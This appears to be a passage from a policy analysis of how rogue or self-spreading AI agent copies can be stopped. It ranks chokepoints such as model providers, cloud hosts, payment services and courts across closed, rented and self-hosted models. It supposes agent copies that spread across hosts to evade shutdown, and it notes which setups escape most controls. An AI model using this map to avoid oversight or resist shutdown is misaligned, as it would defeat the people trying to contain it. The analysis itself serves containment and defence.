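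The company that provides the model is in the best position to stop such an outbreak. Every copy has to send requests to the company, and the harness includes the agent's personality files in those requests, so similar text would appear under many accounts. The company could search for that text and close those accounts together. This works best while only a few companies sell models good enough to run such an agent. It becomes less effective with each new capable open-weight model, because the copies can spread across many hosts, and it fails against copies that run their own model.

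Cloud companies are the next place an agent can be stopped, since a copy without an owner has to run on somebody's server. They could look for servers that constantly call a model, though plenty of legitimate agents do the same. Payment services could cut off the copies' money. These companies would do better to agree on contacts and procedures beforehand, because an outbreak is easiest to end while the copies are few and nearly identical.

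### Ranking the chokepoints

The table ranks the chokepoints for an agent whose owner doesn't want it stopped, with 1 as the most useful. The order is a judgment based on how much of the agent's work each party could stop and how easily the owner could find a substitute.

| Chokepoint | Lab's closed model | Rented open-weight model | Open-weight model on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the model | 1 | 1 | None |
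| Courts and police, acting on the owner | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Websites and other services the agent uses | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Payment services | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud company that hosts the harness | 5 | 5 | Usually none |
| Harness developer and add-on registry | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Labs and hosting companies both rank first among the places where a running agent can be stopped, but a ban by all the frontier labs hurts the owner more than a ban by a host, because the owner has to switch to a weaker model and not just a different host. Hosts would be better able to stop agents if they shared information about banned customers, as banks do about fraud.

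The law ranks higher for closed models because a lab's records can help investigators identify the owner. Hosts may keep fewer records, or be in a country that doesn't cooperate. For a model run at home, investigators have to start from the traces the agent left with its victims.

For careless owners, the order would be nearly reversed. The harness developer would rank near the top, because a safer default setting would reach most of these owners without anyone having to detect anything.

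Websites are the best place to stop an agent whose model runs on private hardware only because the stronger chokepoints are missing. A website can block a break-in or close an account that sends spam, but it can't stop a model that only answers its owner's questions.
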